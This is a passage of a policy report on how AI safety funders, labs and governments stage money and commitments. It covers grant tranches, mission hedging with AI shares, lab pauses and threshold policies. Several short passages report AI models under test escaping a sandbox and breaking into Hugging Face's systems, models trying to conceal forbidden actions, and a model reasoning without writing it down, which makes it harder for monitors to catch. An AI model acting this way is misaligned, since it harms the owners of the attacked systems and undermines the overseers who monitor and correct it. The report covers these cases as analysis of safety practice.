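If timelines are short, Forethought expects the safety community to be fairly rich because of its investments in AI companies, but probably unable to spend most of the money effectively before AI research is automated. The sale restrictions make this worse. A founder who sells in November 2027 and pays for work with a two-year lead time will see results in November 2029, at the end of the short-timeline period.

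A limit on useful spending can make mission hedging worse than holding cash. Suppose the foundation in the earlier example can use only $90 million well in the fast case. Holding cash then produces 185 million units of good on average, while holding AI shares produces 155 million, because the extra money from the shares comes too late to be useful. The shares are the better choice only if the foundation could use more than $120 million in time.

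A foundation of that size might manage it by expanding existing teams. Donors with hundreds of billions of dollars probably could not, unless MacAskill is right that they will be able to hire large numbers of AI systems as researchers during the intelligence explosion. Mission hedging on AI therefore depends largely on whether AI labour can do useful safety work while people can still direct it.

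If timelines are long, the danger is a crash in the value of AI companies. Forethought thinks disappointing progress could cause one, or that competitors could overtake today's leaders. The Nasdaq share index fell by 78% between 2000 and 2002, and a similar fall would cut Anthropic's fund from $97 billion to $21 billion. That is still more than the roughly $8 billion Coefficient Giving has directed to all causes since 2014, so there would still be rich donors after a crash. The most harm would be to groups that had hired staff in expectation of particular promised donations, especially if the donor could withdraw the promise.

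Shares in one company are also an imperfect hedge against AI progress. If a competitor built transformative AI first, Anthropic's shares might fall just as the danger rose. A donor who wanted the hedge would do better with shares in several AI developers and chip makers.

### The collapse of FTX

Safety groups have already lost a major funder in this way. In February 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried and colleagues at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched the FTX Future Fund, which had committed about $160 million in grants by September. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that it probably could not honour many of its grants, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

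Some people had left their jobs to start safety organisations because so much new money was available. After FTX collapsed, they had to compete with more applicants for roughly the old amount of funding. FTX's bankruptcy administrators also tried to recover money that charities had already received.

Bankman-Fried went to prison for fraud, so the comparison with Anthropic has limits. Anthropic has large revenues and publishes audited accounts, and an ordinary fall in its share price wouldn't give anyone a claim on past grants. But a grantee whose next payment depends on a donor selling shares can lose that payment even without fraud.

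Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Having several funders gives less protection if they all hold Anthropic shares, because a fall in the share price could cut all their budgets at once.

### Selling in tranches

A funder can protect its grantees by selling enough shares to cover every grant it has promised. Suppose a foundation owns $100 million of AI shares and has promised $20 million a year for three years. If it sells nothing and the price soon falls by 60%, it has $40 million left and cannot make the third payment. If it sells $60 million of shares at the start, it can make all three payments and still have $16 million left. But selling also reduces its gain if the price rises. After a 60% rise, the foundation would have $124 million in total instead of $160 million.

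Constantinides's objection to fixed schedules also applies to the remaining shares, so a small foundation that wants less exposure should usually sell down to its chosen level at once.

Large holders have better reasons to sell slowly. Anthropic's fund owns almost as many shares as the 980 million the company offered to the public in November, so selling them all quickly would push the price down. Employees often know unpublished company news, but American insider-trading rules allow them to sell under a plan they adopted before they learned it, so setting a schedule in advance also has a legal purpose. Employees should normally donate shares rather than sell them and donate the proceeds, because the company matches gifts of shares and American donors can usually avoid capital gains tax that way.

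Selling early can be very expensive. FTX had invested about $500 million in Anthropic, and its administrators sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, long before the company was worth more than a trillion dollars, because they had to repay creditors and couldn't wait. A safety funder with fixed commitments faces a milder version of the same pressure, which is a reason to make fewer such commitments against shares, as well as to sell some of the shares.

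### When funders own what grantees examine

If a safety group published evidence of dangerous behaviour in Anthropic's models and the share price fell by 10%, the company's fund would lose $9.7 billion and the founders' pledges would lose about $15 billion. A group that depends on this money has a reason to soften its findings, even if no donor asks it to. Donors might also prefer technical research to campaigns for rules that would slow the companies down, and might delay selling their shares while the price keeps rising.

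Some effective altruists therefore want safety donors to sell their AI shares, and compare those who keep them to climate donors who own oil shares. Defenders of mission hedging can reply that one foundation's holding makes almost no difference to a company worth more than a trillion dollars, and that another buyer would probably spend the profits on something less useful. This is a good answer to the charge that the donor is helping the company, but owning the shares could still bias the donor's judgement.

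Giving the shares away removes the donor's personal financial interest. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple behind Coefficient Giving, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so they would not profit from it. The nonprofit's budget still depends on the share price while it holds the shares.

Paying grants in advance deals with more of the problem. An evaluator with three years' salaries in the bank can publish bad news without putting its staff out of work, although it may still worry about renewal. Funders could also disclose their holdings, and an evaluator could seek part of its income from a donor who owns no AI shares.

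## How AI safety grantmakers stage their commitments

AI safety funders differ widely in how far ahead they will commit money, and whether a safety group can secure three years of salaries depends on this. Some funders now approve tens of millions of dollars for two or three years at a time, while others promise nothing beyond the current round.

### Coefficient Giving's expansion

The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. These figures come from its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), an update by the head of that grantmaking.

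Grantees may take years to spend a grant. If Coefficient Giving counts each grant in full on approval, a three-year grant of $68 million adds $68 million to the 2026 total but only about $23 million to each year's spending. The field's spending has therefore probably risen less steeply than these totals.

One reason for the hurry is that the head of grantmaking now expects transformative AI sooner, because of rapid progress in capabilities, AI that can write software on its own, and AI companies' revenue. The other is that large new donors may soon arrive, and organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use such money well. This second reason would still hold if the forecasts changed again and AI were no longer expected soon, provided the donors do arrive.

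In 2025 Claire Zabel started a team at Coefficient Giving to work out what the organization should do if transformative AI arrives within a few years. The other AI teams each cover a subject and hedge across several timelines. The update doesn't give a budget for each timeline, so outsiders can't tell whether the whole portfolio leans towards short timelines, as Ord suspects the field does.

Staff time is the main limit on how much Coefficient Giving can do. It has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* also argues that there are too few grantmakers, though 80,000 Hours is funded largely by grants and recommends the job to its readers.

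When grantmakers are scarce, paying in tranches limits how many groups they can support, because somebody has to review each tranche. Suppose a grantmaker can do 40 full reviews a year. She can look after 40 groups with one-year grants, or 120 with three-year grants. If she also checks on each three-year grantee once in each of the two years between renewals, and a check takes a quarter as long as a full review, she can look after 80.

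### Four large grants

Most of Coefficient Giving's grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. The four AI safety grants below differ in how much they leave undecided.

| Grantee | Amount | Period | What stays open | Closest description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | Not stated | $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs | Large early bet with a triggered tranche |
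| Redwood Research | Over $70 million | Two years | Renewal | Large bet on an existing team |
| Epoch AI | $68 million | Three years | Renewal | Long calendar tranche |
| Jacob Tsimerman's institute | $10 million | Not stated | Any later grant | First tranche |

Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving, aims to use AI to speed up rigorous alignment research. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* splits the grant into a base of $108 million and $52 million that depends on "hiring success and compute needs". The $52 million is the clearest tranche of the four. Its conditions concern how much Resolution can use, so Coefficient Giving can judge them within a year or two even if nobody has learned more about AI timelines.

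The guaranteed base is still a very large bet on a group with no record as an organisation. Venture capitalists would normally split money for such a company into many small stages, whereas Coefficient Giving guaranteed two thirds of the money six weeks after the first conversation. That is easier to defend if the next few years matter most, because the delay from further stages could then do more harm than the stages prevent. Making money conditional on hiring also carries a risk, because it rewards a group for filling posts quickly.

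Conditional money complicates the funder's accounts. If Resolution has a 70% chance of meeting all its conditions and otherwise receives only the base grant, Coefficient Giving should expect to pay about $144 million but must be able to pay $160 million. If its board also included the conditional $52 million in its free reserve, it would be counting that money twice.

Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned, had a record that Coefficient Giving could examine. Redwood's grant averages more than $35 million a year. Epoch AI's grant is a renewal worth more than double what Coefficient Giving gave it over the previous four years. Epoch's annual funding from Coefficient Giving has risen to at least 2.7 times the earlier rate, and Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity.

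Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, is setting up an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million 12 days after first speaking with Tsimerman. The word "initial" leaves room for more funding, but the update gives no conditions for a second payment.

### How other funders divide their money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It allocated $34.33 million in 2025, about $29 million of it to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). A full round takes six to eight months, so SFF also offers Speculation Grants, which most recipients get within a month of approval. SFF subtracts the amount of a Speculation Grant from any larger award the group wins later. Past grantees must apply again for each round, and the people who assess them change.

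The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also has an explicit trigger for releasing money, which is donations from other people. An applicant can take part of its award as a pledge that SFF's donors pay out as others give, according to SFF's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*. In SFF's example, an institute asks for $35,000 outright and $2 for every $1 it raises elsewhere. If SFF recommends $100,000, the institute must raise $32,500 to claim the other $65,000. It can claim money every quarter until a deadline it has chosen.

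The pledge makes a grantee less dependent on Tallinn and uses other donors' judgement as evidence. It may attract less new money than it appears to, because SFF also matches gifts that donors had already promised but not yet paid. It is not legally binding, so a group that relies on it when hiring takes a risk.

Longview Philanthropy advises large donors and also runs the Emerging Challenges Fund, which is closer to a reserve. The fund collects money before choosing grantees, so it can act on urgent opportunities within days. In 2025 it raised $1.5 million from 2,171 donors and made six grants. The amount raised was about 3% of the more than $50 million Longview directed that year.

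Some funders plan around a legal deadline. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants totalling over $1 million. One gave Apart Research $200,000 for a six-month task force to measure how well AI models manipulate people, before the European Union's AI Office was due to gain enforcement powers on 2 August. Funders can plan backwards from a date set by law, but AI timelines give them no fixed date to plan from.

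Small grants let a funder try many people cheaply. In late 2024, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) estimated that $1 million paid for about ten person-years of work, and wrote that most major funders would not make grants smaller than hundreds of thousands of dollars. The fund supports people changing careers and researchers outside large institutions. Its grants work like the seed grants discussed earlier, and achieve their full value only if somebody can support the successful researchers afterwards.

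Calls for proposals set a budget and a closing date. In 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) planned to spend about $40 million over five months through *A Call for AI Safety Research*, and substantially more if the applications were good enough. Cascade's gas buyers similarly have a target and a higher ceiling. In autumn 2026, Astralis Foundation offered about $10 million through *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, and aimed to decide within eight weeks.

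Lightcone Commons gives donors the most flexibility. It is a platform where donors share the cost of projects they all want to fund. They commit nothing in advance and can leave at any time, so grantees bear all the uncertainty about the next round.

A research group can also combine funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five principal supporters, including Coefficient Giving, SFF and Schmidt Sciences, whose 2025 commitments would help FAR.AI grow from 15 researchers to more than 30. FAR.AI expects the money to let it offer long-term jobs and survive changes in funding. It sets goals for 2028 but gives no grant lengths or payment dates, so outsiders can't tell how many months of salaries are secured. Resolution, by contrast, began with Coefficient Giving as its only funder.

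### Renewals in place of triggers

Publicly, these funders set conditions that concern grantees and other donors, and they respond to AI progress by changing what they approve next. None of their published plans ties a payment to an AI capability measure or sets aside a reserve for a particular timeline, though they may have private arrangements.

Coefficient Giving's surge in 2026 was a response of this kind. Its speed weakens one argument for triggered tranches, that prior approval saves time. A funder that can approve $10 million in 12 days gains little from approving it a year earlier, because hiring and research take much longer than the decision. Prior approval would help more at a foundation whose decisions take six months.

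Grantmakers are still debating how to prepare for a sudden loss of money. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) first asks how likely leading AI companies are to lose, say, 80% of their value or revenue within two years. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI. One commenter would have guessed a chance somewhat above 10%. Another comment raised the possibility that safety funding would be worth much less after such a crash.

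### Do longer commitments produce better research?

The best-known evidence comes from biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compares 73 scientists appointed between 1993 and 1995 by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American research funder, with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. The institute usually appoints people for five years, typically renews them at least once, and lets them change direction. The prizewinners relied mainly on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose standard grants last three to five years and pay for a defined project.

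The two groups were not identical at the start, so Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the Hughes scientists in their publications, funding and other characteristics. They estimated that a Hughes appointment had these effects:

- 39% more papers in total
- 96% more papers among the most cited 1%
- 35% more papers that did worse than anything the scientist had published before the appointment

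The Hughes scientists had both more successes and more failures, which suggests that they were taking larger risks. NIH reviewers also gave these scientists' applications worse scores between 2003 and 2008, which fits the idea that their work had become less conventional.

The institute did not choose scientists at random, however, so it may have picked people who were already about to do unusually good work, and no statistical adjustment can rule that out. It also gave them generous budgets, prestige and detailed criticism from eminent reviewers. The study is good evidence for the whole package but cannot show how much of the effect came from the five-year term.

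In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) tried to separate the effect of a grant's length from the effect of its size. In a nationally representative survey, they offered academic researchers hypothetical grants whose features varied at random. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks, and the effects of grant design were small. Researchers would give up very little money for extra time. The survey asked only about hypothetical grants, and most safety researchers have no university post to fall back on. Still, the result is a reason not to expect longer grants to make people bolder while their jobs remain insecure.

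The theory behind the Hughes study also conflicts with the case for staging. Gustavo Manso, one of its co-authors, showed that a funder can better encourage exploration by promising to continue after poor early results, even if stopping would then look efficient. The right to stop a grant is valuable to the funder, but researchers who know the funder will use it have a reason to choose safer projects. Azoulay and colleagues cite a similar finding by Tian and Wang, that start-ups innovate more when their venture capitalists tolerate failure.

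Mario Capecchi worked under that pressure in 1980, when NIH reviewers funded his grant but advised him to drop a plan to alter genes in mammalian cells. He put nearly all his effort into that plan anyway, knowing that he would lose his funding if he had no strong results when the grant ended. He had them within four years, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel prize for the work. Nobody would have noticed the loss if a more cautious scientist had followed the advice.

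### How often foundations commit for several years

The Center for Effective Philanthropy's *New Attitudes, Old Practices* (2020) surveyed 168 chief executives and 105 programme officers at American foundations about multi-year general support, which a grantee can spend on whatever it needs. It found that foundation leaders strongly favoured such grants, but nonprofits rarely received them.

*From Belief to Practice* (Smith, 2026) reports that 80% of foundations in one survey gave single-year general support, while only 32% gave multi-year general support. The multi-year grants averaged nearly $68,000 across three years, and the single-year grants averaged about $51,000. If $68,000 is the total, grantees with multi-year grants received less than half as much per year. Based on Myers and Tham's evidence, many researchers would not accept that much less per year in exchange for a longer grant.

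Other surveys count any multi-year grant, including those for a single project, so they give higher figures. *Flexible, Reliable Funding* (2025), from GEO, an association of grantmakers, shows that the share of foundations making at least one multi-year grant fell from 81% in 2008 to 70% in 2011, after the financial crisis, and reached 87% in 2025. This measure doesn't show how many such grants each foundation makes. A separate 2025 survey of 227 foundation leaders, reported by The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2025), found that 28% had recently given more multi-year grants than in previous years.

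The dip in 2011 matters for safety groups because foundations shortened their commitments when grantees most needed security. The Luther I. Replogle Foundation, one of Smith's examples, tried multi-year grants in 2007 and pulled back from them during the downturn. It later resumed with three-year grants to a few trusted partners, spreading out the payments and asking for no more reports than before. Boards commonly fear being held to multi-year commitments in a bad economy, and a foundation that depends on AI shares for its money has more reason than most to worry.

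### What short tranches cost grantees

A short grant takes up the grantee's time as well as the funder's. If a group's money lasts a year and its funder takes eight months to decide, the group has to apply again after four months, before it has much to show. If employees start looking for other work six months before their pay runs out, a one-year grant pays for only six months of their full attention, while a three-year grant pays for thirty.

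An experienced engineer at an AI company may also reasonably refuse a job that could end at the next grant review, so the groups on the shortest grants may recruit mainly people with fewer alternatives. The manager at LTFF conceded that being a grantee can often be a poor experience, and thought trainees would benefit from an organisation's mentoring and structure.

Frequent reviews favor work that produces results quickly. An evaluation team can finish several tests in a year, but a team trying a new approach to alignment may have only failed attempts to report. A funder who stages both grants in the same way will tend to stop funding the alignment team first, even if its work would be worth more when it succeeds.

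### Guarantees, exit grants and early renewal

Paying a grant in full at the start is the simplest way to protect grantees from a donor's change of mind. The donor MacKenzie Scott makes large unrestricted gifts, at a median of $5 million, to nonprofits with typical budgets of around $7 million. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *5 Things We Just Learned About MacKenzie Scott’s Giving* reports that two years later, recipients held twice as many months of expenses in cash as comparable nonprofits. In effect, Scott moved part of the reserve from her accounts to the grantees', but she can no longer send the money elsewhere if timelines change.

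A guaranteed minimum term is a compromise, as in Resolution's base of $108 million. The Howard Hughes institute guarantees the full first term. Its scientists say the first review is lenient, and that reviewers care more about whether they have started risky new projects than about what they have achieved. The second review is much stricter. A safety funder could copy the lenient first review, but the five-year wait would not always work. A group that started in 2027 would have its first review in 2032, too late to change anything if timelines are short. Five-year terms suit foundational research, while two or three years would suit a team that builds monitors.

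When the institute ends an appointment, it keeps paying for two more years so that the scientist can find other money without closing the laboratory. A safety funder can offer a similar exit grant cheaply. In the earlier example, a funder paid 20 to start a new institute and 80 more only if there was time, and gained 20 on average. Promising a further 5 if the funder stops would reduce the average gain to 17.5. Losing just over 3% of the new institute's value would reduce the gain by the same amount, so the promise is worthwhile if it prevents a larger loss, for instance by keeping good researchers from leaving early.

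A funder can also renew a grant well before the money runs out. Suppose a group spends $2 million a year. The funder guarantees all of the coming year's budget, 60% of the next and 30% of the one after, and tops up the guarantees every year, much as Cascade moves its hedging ladder forward each April. At the start of each year the funder has promised $3.8 million, compared with $6 million for a full three-year grant, and each top-up costs $2 million. If the funder stops topping up, the group still has $1.2 million for the following year and $600,000 for the year after, which works as an exit grant. The drawback is that the funder can't use that $1.8 million for anything else, even if new evidence makes another project more urgent.

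## What AI labs and governments can commit in stages

An AI company can commit more resources to safety, and do it faster, than a foundation can, because it already employs the researchers and controls the computers. It can also withdraw them just as fast, and outsiders may not notice. Governments are slower both to make commitments and to reverse them. A ministry may wait a year for a budget and a legislature may take longer to pass a law, but a company can't exempt itself from a law because a rival has caught up.

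### What a lab can stage

A lab can commit staff, computing power, security work and access for outside assessors in stages. In August 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error, on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold. Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down.

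On 30 November Anthropic announced its own delay. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company pushed back training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by January. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the six weeks as a delay to the model's release. Either way, Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) also reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

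OpenAI and Anthropic have both given outside organizations internal access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The pilot has rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and the timing of publication. Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture access similar to that of employees.

| Resource | Example from 2026 | What the company left open |
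|---|---|---|
| Staff | Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and is moving over 100 more | How long they will stay |
| Computing power | OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of its riskiest work | Which work counts as risky |
| Security | Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks | Whether to extend the delay in January |
| Outside assessment | OpenAI began a pilot with four groups | What later phases will cover |

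A company can give safety researchers more processors within days, but an engineer who has spent years training models needs time to learn security. If that takes three months, a six-week delay will end before the transferred engineers have contributed much. Anthropic's transfers will therefore help later models more than the delayed one, provided the company doesn't move the staff back.

### OpenAI's pledge of a fifth

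In the best-known promise of this kind, OpenAI pledged in July 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a four-year effort to align superintelligent AI. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike led the new Superalignment team. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for more processors. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

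OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had in 2023, which is a fixed amount. Even if the company had kept the promise, that amount would have become a smaller share of its total as it added computing power. If the total tripled every year, the share would fall from 20% in the first year to 6.7% in the second, 2.2% in the third and 0.7% in the fourth. OpenAI also published no schedule of how much the team would get each year, so nobody outside the company could have found it in default before 2027.

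A foundation that promises $20 million a year can use bank statements to show that it paid. Similarly, a lab could report each quarter what share of its current total computing goes to safety, and an outside assessor could check the figure.

An advantage of OpenAI's 2026 monitoring cost over the 2023 pledge is that it grows automatically with the work it covers. But the two 20% figures are not comparable. If the riskiest work uses a quarter of the company's computing power, monitoring adds 5% to the total bill. That spending also goes to watching models, not to research into how to align them. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI was also shifting other resources towards safety.

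### How a promise tied to a threshold works

Most large labs have a safety policy built from conditional promises. The policy names a dangerous capability, the tests that would reveal it, the people who judge the results and the safeguards the company must have if the tests find it. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company holds back training or release. This works like a triggered tranche in a grant, except that the trigger requires safeguards instead of releasing money.

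OpenAI's model Astra tested such a promise. On 7 August 2026 the company said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had critical hacking abilities, and it slowed the model down (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described stronger monitoring and security. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model had crossed the threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

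Because OpenAI acted on a possibility, it paused 25 days sooner than a rule that waits for confirmation would have required. But the threshold was only part of the reason for the pause. In July, OpenAI models under test had escaped their sandbox, a closed test environment, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. It is hard to know whether the threshold alone would have stopped the training.

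Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was also rewriting its threshold policy that month. Outsiders need both the old and new texts to tell whether a revision is sensible or just convenient. Anthropic (2026) calls its own policy voluntary and publishes each version with the changes marked. Three new versions took effect between 29 April and 8 July.

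Dated goals are easier to check than thresholds. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal from February 2026 to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding ways past the company's filters against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for such flaws. Anthropic had only moderate confidence in success, but it declared the goal met on 6 October. The obvious weakness is that Anthropic chose the goal and graded the result itself.

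### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

In its first safety policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. The new version of the policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and relies more on public goals and regular risk reports.

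Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that such one-sided promises made little sense while competitors raced ahead. The company argues that if the most careful developers stop, the least careful will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the company repeated this warning in June and asked for a way for developers to slow down if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage.

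Chris Painter of METR told TIME that without firm thresholds, risk could rise gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm. In November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and its organisers cited the February decision. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, places less of the blame on one company and argues that competition pushes every leading lab to spend too little on safety because falling behind would harm them too much.

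Nine months after giving up the promise, Anthropic delayed a model anyway. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said no incident had prompted the delay. This is some evidence that a lab can slow down without a binding rule, but it was an easy test, since Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Nobody yet knows whether the company would wait six months while a rival took its customers.

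### When a rival has made no such promise

A small example shows why promises by one company tend to fail. Two labs each decide whether to pause, and the scores measure how good the first lab's managers think each result is for their lab.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Lab pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Lab continues | 4 | 1 |

The lab scores higher if it continues, whether or not its rival pauses. The rival faces the same choice, so both continue and score 1, although each would have scored 3 if both had paused. A lab that promises to pause regardless of what its rival does may score 0.

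Suppose each lab promises to pause only as long as the other does. A lab that secretly breaks the deal gets 4 if nobody notices and 1 if the rival finds out and resumes work. If d is the chance of detection, cheating is worth 4 − 3d on average, which is less than the 3 from keeping the promise once d exceeds one third. Outside assessors working inside both companies can therefore make it possible for rivals to believe each other, in addition to checking safety.

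Some existing policies use conditions to loosen commitments. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that Anthropic's policy has allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without them. Suppose a lab with such a clause has five rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of keeping its safeguards. The chance that all five keep them is 59%, so there is a 41% chance that the lab will be allowed to lower its own. The clause may be reasonable for each company that adopts it, but if every company has one, a single developer that proceeds without the safeguards can release all the others from their commitments.

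Mengesha proposes a public registry in which labs, cloud providers and governments file their plans in advance, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside. Companies could post bonds that they forfeit if they fail to act. If a delay would cost a lab $500 million and there is a 50% chance that the registry would establish a breach, the bond has to exceed $1 billion to change the lab's decision. Few companies would volunteer to post a bond that large. Mengesha also suggests rewards, such as access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts.

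A regulator can get a company to keep a promise more easily when it has power over something the company wants. In October 2025, OpenAI needed California's attorney general not to oppose its restructuring, and agreed that within a year it would add a director who sat only on its nonprofit's board. It appointed the safety researcher Paul Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign site, calls this the bare minimum because nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sit on the company's board too. The complaint is fair, but the deadline worked, and nobody had comparable power to enforce the pledge of computing power.

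Amodei would rather rely partly on companies copying each other's safety practices. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that other companies become interested in a particular safety practice when recruits tell them it is why they chose Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that this happens but objects that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence, and that Anthropic's best practices are still far from adequate.

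Labs may copy easy practices from each other, such as publishing a risk report. They are less likely to copy long delays, and Amodei himself now wants a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait voluntarily. If a lab produced a new generation every 120 days, the legal wait would lengthen the cycle by 50% to 75% and the voluntary one by 12%. The difference roughly indicates how much a lab is willing to give up on its own.

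### Research that pays off within 18 months

Labs also stage their research by deciding how soon it should produce results. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, mainly tried to explain fully how neural networks work by breaking them into parts that people can understand. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explains that over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

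This is partly because the models have become harder to supervise from outside. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so a monitor that reads the written reasoning may miss more. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions, and Anthropic needs people who can work out why. The team's tools already contribute to Anthropic's monitors, though Lindsey does not consider the tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

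Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team moved from the ambitious goal of reverse-engineering models to trying to solve problems directly, where it could measure progress.

Short-horizon research is a sensible use of staff for a lab that expects decisive events by 2028. Work begun now that takes 18 months would be ready in June 2028. But two leading teams have shortened their horizons, so less of the field's effort is going into a complete understanding of neural networks, which might matter most if decisive events don't come until 2045.

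A foundation could pay for some of that work, but it should first ask why the labs left. Lindsey also reports that a complete account has proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text is going well. A funder has a good reason to step in if it disagrees with the labs only about timelines, but not if it also doubts the method.

### Annual budgets, settlements and contingency funds

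Legislatures approve most public money one year at a time, and officials can seldom promise more than has been approved. In the United States, if Congress has not passed full-year funding by 1 October, when the financial year starts, agencies often continue under a temporary law at roughly the previous year's rate and generally cannot start new programmes. An institute that needs to double its staff after an alarming test result may have to wait for an unrelated budget dispute to end.

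Multi-year settlements give more security. Britain's 2025 Spending Review set departments' day-to-day budgets until March 2029 and their investment budgets until March 2030. The government plans to hold a review every two years, each covering at least three years, so that settlements overlap. This resembles the rolling ladder that Cascade uses to buy gas. The settlements aren't guaranteed, because Parliament still votes on the money every year and ministers can reopen the plans.

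Governments can use contingency funds as reserves. Britain's Contingencies Fund lends departments money for urgent work before Parliament has approved the spending, and they repay it after the vote. The fund is normally capped at 2% of the previous year's authorised spending, but Parliament raised the cap to 50% in 2020 for the pandemic. A fund like this could cover a sudden expansion of AI testing many times over, but it cannot supply the trained evaluators needed to do the work.

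Project BioShield, an American programme against biological weapons, is closer to what a safety planner needs. In 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for the programme to buy medicines and vaccines that had no ordinary market. Companies could start developing products because they knew the government had the money to buy them, and the government paid mainly on delivery. In 2006 it cancelled an $877.5 million contract for an anthrax vaccine after the supplier, VaxGen, missed a milestone. A government could make similar offers for secure computing hardware or tools for checking what AI systems do, but it would have to define success well enough to know when to pay.

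### The British and American institutes

The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models for the government and funds research. It grew out of a taskforce, to which ministers committed £100 million in 2023, and says its budget is about £66 million a year. That money pays for a standing capacity, which RAND recommends however long AI timelines turn out to be.

The institute's grants programme, the Alignment Project, began in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. It offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million and access to cloud computing. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The institute announced the first 60 projects that month and planned a second round. Because OpenAI provided about a fifth of the announced total and the institute tests OpenAI's models, the institute has to keep its evaluators separate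 from its fundraising.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has had far less money. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, and up to $10 million for 2026. The British budget is more than eight times as large at recent exchange rates. This comparison overstates the gap somewhat, because the American centre can borrow experts and facilities from other agencies. But small annual budgets cause the same hiring problems as short grants, and make it hard to build tests that take two years.

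### Laws that take effect in steps

Legislators stage obligations much as funders stage money. They pass a law, give companies time to prepare and bring in the harder duties later. The table compares the dates of some of these stages with the end of 2029, the latest a short timeline could come true.

| Law | Date | What begins | Time left before the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, reports of serious incidents within 15 days | 4 years |
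| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2026 | Enforcement of duties that began a year earlier | 3 years 5 months |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | 3 years |
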